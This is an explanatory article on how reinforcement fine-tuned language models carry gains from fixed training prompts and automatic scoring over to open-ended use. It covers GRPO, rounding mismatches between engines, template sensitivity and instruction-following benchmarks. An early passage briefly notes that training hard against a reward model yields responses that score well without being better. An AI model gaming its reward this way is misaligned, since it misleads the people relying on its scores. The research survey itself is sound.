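# Training-inference mismatch in reinforcement fine-tuned models: fixed prompts and automatic scoring against open-ended use

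## What reinforcement fine-tuning holds fixed, and how a mismatch is measured

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) further trains a language model that can already write. The model answers a question several times, a program or a second model scores the answers, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The method became widely known with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that learned much of its mathematical reasoning this way.

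Reinforcement fine-tuning takes its questions from a fixed collection. In the form of the method that DeepSeek-R1 made popular, a computer program scores the answers, which works only where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. People who later use the model ask whatever they like in their own words, leave out what they think is obvious, and sometimes ask for what nobody could answer. Training-inference mismatch, in the broad sense, is the difference between these two sets of conditions ("inference" is the engineers' word for running a finished model). The practical question is how much of what a model gained in training carries over to open-ended use.

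### From prompt to update

A model might be trained on a school arithmetic problem whose answer, 42, is stored in a file. The model receives the problem as its prompt, the text it has to continue, and writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so eight attempts, called rollouts, usually give eight different responses. A checking program, the verifier, then extracts the final number from each rollout and compares it with 42. This check can be very simple. The grading instructions printed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) amount to finding the answer in its marked box, rounding if necessary, and testing whether it equals the reference. Finally, an update changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, and the process repeats with the next batch of prompts.

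Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. Their verifier gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

Supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler method, needs a written answer for every prompt, and the model learns to reproduce that answer token by token. RFT needs only a way to score the model's responses. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on this stage of training, contrasts updating the model on each token with judging the whole response. It adds that scoring also gives the model examples of what to avoid, which imitation does not.

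The textbook makes that point about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT. RLHF differs from RLVR in where the score comes from. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. A reward model can score any response, even a poem, without a reference answer. But the score is an estimate, and training hard against it tends to produce responses that score well without being better. A verifier's scores are dependable, but only a fairly narrow range of tasks can be scored that way. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the verifier's, the results were noisier than with the verifier alone. Developers do use both kinds of score on one model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-R1 went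 through one stage with only rule-based rewards and a later one that added preference scores for helpfulness and safety.

### The objective, and a worked example

Written as a formula, training looks for the weights θ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt from the training collection D, y is a rollout, π_θ(y | x) is the model's probability of producing y given x, and R is the reward. J is the average reward that the model's own answers earn on the training prompts. The formula has no term for prompts outside D. Training also changes the answers to those prompts, because the same weights produce them, but the objective doesn't measure whether they improve.

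To raise J, the procedure has to know which rollouts did better than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the expectation from the rollouts themselves. It samples a group of G rollouts for each prompt and gives rollout i the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose two of the eight attempts at the arithmetic problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each of the other six gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. In proportion to these numbers, the update raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the other six, including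 tokens in sensible steps.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, so a single correct rollout among eight would get +2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

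GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that needs less compute. PPO trains a separate value model to predict the expected reward, and it clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, often to between 0.8 and 1.2, to limit how far one batch can move the model. Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which grows with the distance between the model's distribution over answers and that of a reference copy, usually the model before RFT. This gives some protection against unwanted change elsewhere. Lambert and colleagues found that runs which drifted further from the starting point generally had lower average scores across their whole set of tests. But the penalty, like the reward, is computed only on the training prompts, and some later recipes, *AgentMath* (2025) among them, drop it to encourage exploration.

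### What stays the same throughout training

Tülu 3 is the clearest example of how much D and R hold fixed, because its developers published nearly the whole recipe. The training collection held 29,946 prompts. Of these, 7,473 came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 7,500 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The remaining 14,973 were ordinary instructions with a checkable constraint. In experiments on GSM8K alone, the model went through the same 7,473 problems about 13 times.

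Tülu 3's developers put the same eight worked examples before every GSM8K training problem that the test would later use. Fixed wording like this around a question is called a prompt template. *DeepSeek-Inspired Exploration of RL-based LLMs and Synergy with Wireless Networks* (Qiao et al., 2025) describes a similar approach for DeepSeek-R1, whose developers put the training questions into one specific reasoning format. Tülu 3's other prompts included only constraints for which somebody had written a checking function.

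Every mathematical prompt had a reference answer, so a reply of "this cannot be solved" was always wrong and scored zero, like a bad guess. A request for a missing detail also scored zero, because the prompt was supposed to contain the whole task and the exchange ended after the model's first response. Responses were capped at 2,048 tokens, or 1,024 for GSM8K, and a response that was unfinished at the cap received a 10-point penalty. Scoring was pass or fail, so a rambling derivation that ended with the right number scored the same as a clear one.

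This narrowness is reasonable, because a verifier can only score what it can check and long rollouts take a lot of compute. Templates and length caps vary between developers, and some now train on conversations of several turns. Still, the usual recipe fixes six things: the template, the set of checkable demands, the existence of an answer, a complete request in a single turn, the maximum length, and pass-or-fail scoring.

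Any of these fixed conditions can change once the model is in use. Researchers have closely studied seven such changes: reworded prompts, instructions outside the checkable list, unanswerable or ambiguous questions, real multi-turn conversations, higher limits on answer length, code that has to satisfy a project's maintainers as well as its tests, and open-ended requests where quality is a matter of judgement.

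### Measuring the gap

RFT's contribution is the trained model's gain over its starting model, which is the same model just before RFT began. Measuring the harm from a mismatch therefore takes four scores, one for each model under the training conditions and one for each under the changed conditions. The drop in the trained model's score is nearly useless by itself because it leaves out the starting model. The mismatch gap is the gain under the changed conditions minus the gain under the training conditions. The numbers in the following table are invented, and each is a percentage of problems solved.

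| Conditions | Starting model | Trained model | Gain | Mismatch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 40 | 60 | +20 | |
| Changed: harder for both models | 25 | 45 | +20 | 0 |
| Changed: partial transfer | 35 | 43 | +8 | −12 |
| Changed: reversal | 35 | 30 | −5 | −25 |

When the change simply makes the task harder for both models, the trained model and the starting model each lose 15 points, so the gain from RFT is intact. Under partial transfer, the trained model is still the better one to use, but by less than its developers would have hoped. Under reversal, the user would have been better off with the starting model. These outcomes call for different decisions, but the trained model's scores alone (45, 43 and 30) are not enough to distinguish them, because the first two are almost the same.

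Tülu 3 shows how comparing a model with another company's can misrepresent the effect of RLVR. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the final 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.2%, three points below the 71.2% of Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model. RLVR accounts for at most half a point of that gap, because Lambert and colleagues also tested the model they had before RLVR, which scored 68.7%. On average over six safety tests, the score fell slightly during RLVR, from 87.2% to 85.5%, but the comparison with Meta's model hides this loss because Meta's scored only 75.2%.

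These are not mismatch gaps, because MMLU and the safety tests differ from the training problems in subject and difficulty as well as in form. Difficulty matters because the gap is measured in percentage points, and scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the new test is so hard that both models solve 2% of it, a gain of 20 points can't appear there, and the resulting gap of −20 reflects only the test's difficulty. An easy test also hides gains, because a starting model that scores 95% can improve by at most five points.

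The clean design keeps the same problems and changes one thing about them, such as the wording. This is sometimes impossible, for example when testing a model on unanswerable questions, which have to be new questions. The best available check is then to look for material on which the starting model does about as well as it did under training conditions.

Chance also affects the gap, more than the size of many published differences suggests. With 500 problems and scores near 50%, each of the four scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the gap calculated from them has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the errors are independent. A gap of −12 points would then be hard to attribute to chance, but a gap of −4 would be very weak evidence of a mismatch. Using the same problems for all four scores usually reduces the gap's standard error.

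Even a well-established gap doesn't show what RFT taught the model. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) reports a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can substitute for correct ones in some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. In such cases, some of the gain under training conditions presumably comes from something other than better mathematics, and familiarity with the expected format is an obvious candidate. That part of the gain should disappear first when the format changes. Losing it would be less alarming than it looks, because it didn't reflect an improvement in mathematics.

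### The numerical meaning of the same phrase

In most engineering papers, "training-inference mismatch" has a narrower meaning. An RFT system usually runs one model on two pieces of software: a rollout engine, built for speed, writes the answers, and a training engine computes the updates. Both load the same weights, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens because of rounding. Computers round as they calculate, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends on the order of addition, and the two engines use different kernels (the low-level routines that run on the chip), which add in different orders. The usual number format, BF16, is also coarse: the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the rollout engine continued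 "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine's most likely continuation was a colon and a new line. The same study compared training a 30-billion-parameter model with an ordinary rollout engine and with one built to match the training engine bit for bit. With the ordinary engine, the rounding differences made the reward on a held-out mathematics competition fall from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while with the matched engine it reached 0.534. That model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Such models are affected most because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks are chosen, as Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

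Researchers disagree about which of several remedies is needed. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, run both engines in FP16, a format with finer steps and a smaller range, and report a discrepancy about 24 times smaller over whole responses. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes making the two engines agree exactly, with which training reached a higher reward but ran 2.4 times slower. Importance weighting leaves the discrepancy in place and multiplies each update by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, capped so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that most such corrections only postponed the collapse in their runs, and that changing the number format did not prevent it either. They succeeded by starting to lower the learning rate, which scales each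 update, after the model's answers had suddenly grown longer. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, partly explain these conflicting results. The rounding discrepancy stays roughly constant, but a second discrepancy, from rollout engines that run on out-of-date weights, grows with every update. One correction matched ideal training, at 46.5% test accuracy, when rounding was the only problem, but ended at 12.2% when out-of-date weights were the only problem.

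All of this concerns two computations of one model on one prompt. It would happen even if users' prompts matched the training prompts exactly, and fixing it would not change the difference between the two sets of prompts. It can, however, distort a measurement of that difference. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, report that the full-precision copy of a model saved after training can score 12 to 50 points below the rounded copy that produced its rollouts. Testing the rounded copy under the training template and the saved copy under a new one could therefore produce a large mismatch gap caused entirely by rounding. Using the same engine and number format for all four scores is an easy precaution.

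## One prompt template in training, other wordings in use

The prompt template is the easiest of RFT's fixed conditions to change on its own, because the questions and reference answers can stay the same. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed it for models that read images as well as text. RFT added 2.3 percentage points to one model's average score with the training template, but with other templates the trained model scored 0.6 points below its starting model.

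### The template stress test

Tang and colleagues started from two open models by Alibaba, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained separate versions of each on school exam questions with figures, on medical images and on documents. The basic recipe used a single prompt template and trained with GRPO, which compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt.

They then tested the models on seven benchmarks. MMK12, MathVista and the physics part of OlympiadBench contain exam questions. VQA-RAD, PathVQA and GMAI-MMBench cover medical images, and DocVQA covers documents. They ran each model on every benchmark once with the training template and once with templates drawn from a pool of up to 15 that word the same request differently. The new templates can also specify a different marker around the final answer.

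The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs, with the training template first and the new templates second. The last three columns are calculated from these scores.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After GRPO | Gain, training template | Gain, new templates | Mismatch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 | 53.1 → 54.1 | 54.9 → 54.1 | +1.8 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
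| MathVista | 68.4 → 69.6 | 70.1 → 65.7 | +1.7 | −3.9 | −5.6 |
| OlympiadBench physics | 8.5 → 7.2 | 7.5 → 5.9 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| VQA-RAD | 64.7 → 66.3 | 73.5 → 71.2 | +8.8 | +4.9 | −3.9 |
| PathVQA | 43.0 → 42.4 | 48.1 → 41.4 | +5.1 | −1.0 | −6.1 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 44.8 → 42.4 | 42.1 → 39.7 | −2.7 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| DocVQA | 66.8 → 67.2 | 69.1 → 66.7 | +2.3 | −0.5 | −2.8 |

New templates left the starting model's score about the same on average, but lowered the score of the GRPO-trained model by an average of 2.9 points. Both models were given the same kind of test, so the drop can't be due to harder templates, and the extra sensitivity must come from the training.

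On MathVista, GRPO raised the score from 68.4% to 70.1% with the training template, a gain of 1.7 points. With new templates, the starting model's score rose slightly to 69.6%, but the trained model's score fell to 65.7%, 3.9 points below the starting model. The mismatch gap is −3.9 − 1.7 = −5.6 points.

With new templates, the GRPO model scored below the starting model on five of the seven benchmarks, level with it on MMK12 and above it only on VQA-RAD. That count overstates the effect of changing templates, because the GRPO model was already behind on OlympiadBench physics and GMAI-MMBench with the training template. Something else about the training must have hurt it there. The new templates turned a gain into a loss on MathVista, PathVQA and DocVQA, but only the MathVista loss is larger than 1.5 points, and Tang and colleagues treat differences smaller than that as inconclusive.

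The evidence for the gaps is stronger than the evidence for the reversals. PathVQA has 6,761 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The PathVQA gap of −6.1 is about five times the standard error of the gap. MathVista has 1,000 questions, and its gap is a little under twice the gap's standard error, even before adjusting for the shared questions.

The gain on VQA-RAD transferred partially, with the GRPO model keeping 4.9 of the 8.8 points it had gained. Tang and colleagues also gave the models eight attempts at each of these questions, using the training template. The starting model found the right answer at least once for 77.0% of the questions, and the GRPO model for 75.7%. So the gain on single attempts seems to come mostly from giving right answers more reliably, rather than from solving questions the starting model couldn't. Such a gain could easily depend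 on a familiar prompt.

The effect was smaller on Qwen3-VL-8B. The starting model's average change was +0.3 points and the GRPO model's was −1.3, an average mismatch gap of −1.6. With new templates, the GRPO model fell below its starting model on three benchmarks (MathVista, PathVQA and GMAI-MMBench). All seven of the GRPO model's changes were negative, while six of the starting model's seven were positive, which is hard to attribute to chance. Individually, though, the GRPO model's changes are weak evidence of a problem, because five were within the 1.5 points treated as inconclusive and the other two, −1.6 on MathVista and −1.8 on PathVQA, barely exceeded it.

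### A harsher test that also changes the task

In a second, "dynamic" evaluation, Tang and colleagues also paraphrased questions, added irrelevant sentences, shuffled or added answer options, turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, and cropped images, rotated them or added noise.

Some of these changes make a question harder for any model. On MathVista, the Qwen2.5 starting model fell from 68.4% to 21.4% and the GRPO model from 70.1% to 21.6%, because many questions no longer included their answer options. On DocVQA, every version of both models lost 20 points or more. The starting model lost nearly as much as the trained one, so these losses come almost entirely from the harder test.

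On VQA-RAD, by contrast, the Qwen2.5 starting model rose from 64.7% to 66.1% under the dynamic evaluation, while the GRPO model fell from 73.5% to 61.4%. The GRPO model went from 8.8 points above the starting model to 4.7 points below it, a mismatch gap of −13.5. The gap for Qwen3-VL-8B was −13.2, and these two gaps are the largest in the study. However, the benchmark has only 451 questions, and the score averages over all the alterations, so it isn't clear whether changes to the wording, answer options or images caused the drop. Tang and colleagues describe the dynamic evaluation as a broad test of robustness that may occasionally change the right answer. The template stress test is better evidence about the effect of wording.

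### One reward for two kinds of failure

Tang and colleagues propose two causes. One lies in the reward, which in a typical recipe is the product of two checks:

$$V = V_f \cdot V_c$$

V_f is 1 if the response has the requested format and 0 otherwise, and V_c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct answer in the wrong format therefore scores zero, just like a wrong answer.

Suppose a model generates 100 rollouts for one prompt. Half have the right answer, a fifth have the right format, and the two are independent. The 10 rollouts with both get a reward of 1. GRPO gives the other 90 the same negative advantage, though 40 of them have the right answer in the wrong format and 50 have a wrong answer.

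To measure how much of the reward signal concerns the answer, Tang and colleagues split the variance of the reward into two parts. One part is the variation between rollouts with and without the right format. The other is the variation among rollouts with the same format result, and only a difference in correctness can produce it. Its share of the total is

$$\frac{1-p_c}{1-p_f\,p_c}$$

where p_f is the probability of the right format and p_c the probability of the right answer. For the example, the share is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. If the model uses the right format 90% of the time, the share rises to 0.5 / 0.55, or 0.91. The formula assumes that format and correctness are independent. If well-formatted responses are also more often correct, the share is lower for the same overall accuracy.

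This only partly explains the stress test. The share is low while the model is still learning the format and approaches 1 once it has learned it. That explains why much of early training goes toward learning the format, but not why a model that has mastered one format should later do worse with another. The share also describes only the reward, and Tang and colleagues call it a proxy for what happens to the model's weights.

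### Two models that training cannot separate

The other proposed cause is that training on one template doesn't determine how a model behaves on others. Suppose every training prompt asks for the answer in a box. A model that always boxes its answer and a model that puts its answer wherever the prompt asks would both earn the maximum reward if they answered every training question correctly, so the training objective doesn't favour the second model.

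Now suppose that 30% of the prompts in use ask for the answer on a separate line after the word "Result", and that a program reads only that line. The model that always uses a box gets nothing for these prompts, so its average reward is 0.3 lower. In general, Tang and colleagues show that the difference is at least

$$m_B \cdot \Delta_R$$

where m_B is the share of test prompts with the unseen format and Δ_R is the distance between the highest and lowest possible reward. In the example, that is 0.3 × 1.

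The number of templates in the test had roughly the effect expected from this. On the exam questions that resembled the training material, the GRPO model's accuracy fell from 49.5% with one template to 47.7% with five, and stayed there with more. If the test includes the training template and uses all templates equally often, the share of questions using an unseen template is 0 with one template, 80% with five and 93% with fifteen, so most of the loss should appear by five. Tang and colleagues claim only a qualitative match.

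The argument proves only that training *permits* the inflexible model, since the flexible model is an equally good solution. Which one training produces depends on factors the argument doesn't cover, such as how the starting model behaves and how far training moves it. Here the starting model handled new templates well, and a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, might have preserved some of that ability. Tang and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so their gaps may be larger than those of recipes that keep it.

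Both models in the example also get the answer right. The inflexible one fails because a program can't find the answer where it looks for it, though a person reading the response might not mind. An accuracy score combines this kind of failure with mistakes in reading the image or working out the problem. The distinction matters a great deal for a chatbot, but it may not matter much for a hospital system that passes answers to other software.

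### Training for other wordings

The simplest remedy is to vary the template during training. Tang and colleagues tried GRPO with five templates, then extended it into Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), which adds a new reward, an adversary and a consistency term.

The new reward has three levels: +1 for a correct answer in the requested format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format, and −1 for a response with no answer in the requested place. This separates wrong answers from formatting failures, although a correct answer in the wrong format still ranks below a wrong answer in the right format. To distinguish between responses at the same level, PIRL adds 0.01 times a score between 0 and 1 from a fixed language model that judges whether the response supports the reference answer. A weight this small would normally make the score irrelevant, so PIRL rescales the two parts of the reward separately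 within each group of rollouts before combining them.

Tang and colleagues prove that this reward always keeps some variation among responses with the same format result, however rarely the model gets the format right. But with a weight of 0.01, the guaranteed share of the variance is at most about 0.0025%. They acknowledge that the constant can be loose, and the real share may be far higher, but the proof gives little reason to expect a practical benefit.

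The adversary changes embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token before processing it. It searches for a small change to the instruction embeddings that lowers the model's reward, and leaves the image, the question and the right answer unchanged. The search takes four steps. At each step, the model writes four rollouts, and the adversary uses their rewards to estimate which direction lowers the reward most, then moves the embeddings that way. The total change cannot exceed 10% of the typical length of an instruction embedding. The changed embeddings need not correspond to any sentence a person could type, which is a weakness if the aim is to prepare for real rewordings, but the method doesn't need a list of paraphrases.

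The consistency term then compares the model's next-token probabilities under the altered and original instructions and penalises the difference. It holds the original probabilities fixed, so training pulls the model's behaviour under the altered instructions towards its normal behaviour. The term doesn't measure correctness, so a model that gave the same wrong answer under every wording would incur no penalty from it.

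The next table averages the gains over the starting model across all seven benchmarks. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Starting model | Training | Gain, training template | Gain, new templates | Mismatch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, one template | +2.3 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, five templates | +1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PIRL | +2.9 | +2.8 | −0.1 |
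| Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO, one template | +2.1 | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO, five templates | +1.6 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PIRL | +2.9 | +2.1 | −0.9 |

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training with five templates removed more than half of the gap. The average change under stress shrank from −2.9 points to −1.1, and with PIRL it was about 0. On Qwen3-VL-8B, training with five templates narrowed the gap a little, but only because the model gained less with the training template. Its average score with new templates was no better than after single-template GRPO.

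Training with several templates can reduce the drop in accuracy on new templates and still leave the model less accurate on them. On VQA-RAD, the Qwen2.5 model dropped by 1.3 points after training with five templates and by 2.3 after training with one, but the five-template model scored lower with new templates, at 69.7% against 71.2%. Training with more templates can also lower accuracy on the original template. On OlympiadBench physics, the Qwen3 model scored 21.5% after training with five templates and 27.1% after training with one, though on MathVista the same change raised its score by 3.7 points.

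The benefit of PIRL's additional components is less clear than the table suggests. Tang and colleagues removed parts of the method and retested the Qwen2.5 model on the exam questions. The average change under stress was −2.3 points for single-template GRPO, −0.9 for PIRL without the five templates, 0.0 for PIRL without the adversary, and +0.6 for the full method. Plain GRPO with five templates changed by −0.6 on the same benchmarks, within 1.5 points of the full method. Tang and colleagues concede that these experiments don't show that either the three-level reward or the adversary is individually necessary once training uses several templates. The adversary lengthened training by about 25%, so a developer with a limited budget could reasonably start with varied templates alone.

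The strongest evidence for PIRL is its higher scores on medical images. On PathVQA with new templates, the Qwen2.5 model reached 48.5% after PIRL and 43.2% after GRPO with five templates. But the component tests covered only exam questions, so this difference can't be attributed to any one part of PIRL. In the medical results, the changes under stress for GRPO with five templates are also identical to a tenth of a point for the two starting models on all three benchmarks (−1.3, −2.6 and −1.3), and so are PIRL's (+0.8, −0.8 and −2.7). Two different models would very rarely agree so closely six times, so it would be unwise to count the Qwen3 medical results as independent confirmation until someone explains the match.

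### Perturbing the model instead of the prompt

In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also add disturbances during RFT, but to the network itself. They are concerned with compression, which makes a finished model cheaper to run. Pruning deletes parts of the network, and quantization stores its weights with fewer bits.

Their agents, built on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, shopped in a simulated web store called WebShop and did household tasks in a text environment called ALFWorld. After ordinary RFT, the shopping agent succeeded in 57.0% of tasks. Pruning 20% of the channels in its feed-forward layers reduced this to 2.3%, while storing its weights in six bits reduced it to 45.2%. The household agent's success rate fell less, from 87.6% to 41.7% after pruning and to 87.0% with six-bit weights.

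Wang and colleagues then added random noise to these channels during training, with less noise where the agent's performance was most sensitive to it. The resulting shopping agent succeeded in 60.0% of tasks before compression, 12.4% after pruning and 55.7% with six-bit weights. Equal noise on every channel was worse than no noise, with success rates of 50.6% before compression and 0.3% after pruning. Badly distributed disturbance during training can evidently do harm, which may also be relevant to PIRL's adversary.

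These experiments don't test rewording, and robustness to pruning may not carry over to new prompts. The main results also don't include the agent before RFT, so readers can't calculate a mismatch gap from them or tell how much of the fragility RFT caused. A very small model might handle pruning poorly on tasks of 15 or 50 steps regardless of its training.

### Why reasoning can help while narrow training hurts

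Sensitivity to wording also occurs outside image questions and small models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered text-only questions without changing the right answer and gave them to finished models from several companies. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they applied several alterations of each type and recorded the one that hurt performance most.

Paraphrasing the prompt did little harm to most models. The most harmful type of paraphrase lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model from Anthropic, and 0.5 points for Qwen3-32B. OpenAI's GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, was an exception and dropped 5.7 points. Changes to individual words, such as typos and missing spaces, lowered these three models' scores by between 6.5 and 9.3 points. Adding a few quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt lowered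 Llama 3.1 8B's score by as much as 21.6 points.

The paraphrases may have been too easy, since another language model, GPT-4o, wrote them and could have made the questions clearer. The typo test was hard, since each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo by default. Ordinary users' prompts presumably fall somewhere in between.

Romanou and colleagues also found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. A gain from RFT measured with only one wording may be similarly unreliable, because it also comes from comparing two models, the starting model and its trained version, which often score only a few points apart.

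Romanou and colleagues then tested whether chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, makes it less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions with typos, missing function words or extra spaces. Its accuracy fell by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought, from 92.00% to 89.21%, and by 2.38 points with it, from 93.02% to 90.64%. The difference between these drops is statistically significant, but they call it "quite small". It looks even smaller in terms of errors, because the alterations raised the error rate by about a third in both cases, from 8.0% to 10.8% without chain-of-thought and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it.

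GPT-5, acting as a judge, also rated the quality of the reasoning slightly lower when the question contained these alterations, and lower ratings went with more wrong answers. Writing out the steps probably helps a model recover the meaning of a garbled question, as long as the garbling doesn't also disrupt the reasoning.

This is compatible with the finding that RFT, which is supposed to improve reasoning, made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more sensitive to wording, because the two studies varied different things. Romanou and colleagues took one finished model and changed whether it reasoned in writing before answering. Tang and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed the model's weights by training it on a single template. A model can become dependent on its template during training and still benefit from reasoning when it answers.

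The alterations also differed. Typos damage the question, and a model can often repair them by thinking about what the user meant. A new template changes only the instructions around the question, sometimes including where the answer has to go. More reasoning doesn't help a model that has learned to put its answer in a box regardless of the instructions. Anthropic has presumably also trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a far wider range of prompts than the one-template recipe allows, so its small losses on paraphrases don't show that narrow training is safe.

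*Brittlebench* can't confirm or refute the PIRL results for text because it compares finished models with one another and contains no controlled comparison of a model before and after RFT. A text-only replication would need a starting model, a version trained on one template and a version trained on several, all tested with the same new templates. It should also separately count responses that contain the right answer in the wrong place, because developers can fix those by changing the program that reads the answer.

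## A fixed list of checkable instructions, and instructions outside it

Varied templates prepare a model for new wordings of the same request. Users also add constraints, such as a word limit or a banned phrase, and a verifier can reward only those that someone has written a check for. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a list of checkable constraints. The model became much better at obeying checkable constraints outside the list, but much worse at ordinary chat.

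### Three lists of constraints

The usual test of this skill is IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 541 prompts. Each prompt contains one to three constraints based on a list of 25 templates, and a short Python function checks each constraint. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin and colleagues argued that most models had overfitted to the list, learning the 25 templates rather than the general skill. Some developers had trained for the benchmark. Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 model, for example, describes making training data from IFEval's categories.

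Pyatkin and colleagues therefore wrote 58 new constraints for a benchmark they called IFBench and 29 more for training, which they called IFTrain. IFBench adds its constraints to 300 prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. Human annotators confirmed that each constraint suited its prompt.

| List | Example | What the checking function has to do |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 25 templates | Use at most N sentences | Split the response into sentences, count them and compare the count with N |
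| IFTrain, 29 templates | Start and end with the same word | Compare the first word with the last |
| IFBench, 58 templates | No two consecutive words may share a first letter | Compare each word's first letter with the next word's |

None of these checks depends on whether the response answers the request.

Some of the "unseen" test constraints also closely resemble training constraints. Both lists include an instruction to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. IFTrain has an instruction to include one palindrome, and IFBench has one to include ten, each at least five characters long. Part of any gain on IFBench will therefore come from constraints similar to those used in training.

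### A gain that carries over

The main experiment started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, but before the model's own RLVR stage. Pyatkin and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on prompts that combined ordinary requests with constraints from IFEval and IFTrain, a recipe they call IF-RLVR. The reward adds up the constraints that a response satisfies.

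| Benchmark | Starting model | After IF-RLVR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | +11.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | +19.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 83.2 | −1.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | −2.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 33.5 | 21.3 | −12.2 |

The improvement on IFBench is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance, and it rules out a reversal on new checkable constraints. Whether the skill transferred fully or partially depends on the measure. In percentage points, the model gained more on the new constraints than on the old ones, with a mismatch gap of +8.0. But the starting model could gain at most 18.9 points on IFEval. Training removed 59% of its failures there and 26% of its failures on IFBench. The share of failures removed seems the fairer measure when one test is so close to its ceiling, and by that measure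 the skill transferred partially.

The improvement varied by type of constraint. On IFBench's word-level constraints, the score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, while on counting constraints it rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. Several of the word-level constraints, including palindromes and keyword positions, closely resemble constraints in IFTrain.

### Did models overfit IFEval?

Pyatkin and colleagues' main evidence of overfitting is the gap between models' scores on the two benchmarks. Models that did well on IFEval, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. But IFBench's constraints are harder as well as new, because Pyatkin and colleagues looked for challenging ones. One asks for two statements to every question, and another for alternating words with odd and even numbers of syllables. A model that had never been trained on IFEval's list would presumably also find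 these harder than a word limit. The gap in scores therefore can't show how much of the drop is due to novelty and how much to difficulty.

A better experiment varied only the numbers in the training constraints. Many templates have a slot for a number N, as in "use at most N sentences". In one run, N was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. A second run used the test range in training, and a third used a wider range that included it. All three models took the same IFEval test, so differences in test difficulty can't explain differences between the models.

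The model trained on a different range of values consistently scored below the other two. The model trained on the wider range did about as well as the one trained on the matching range, and often better. So part of what a model learns about a constraint is tied to the values it practised with, even when the wording stays the same. This is direct evidence of narrow learning, which the comparison between benchmarks only suggests.

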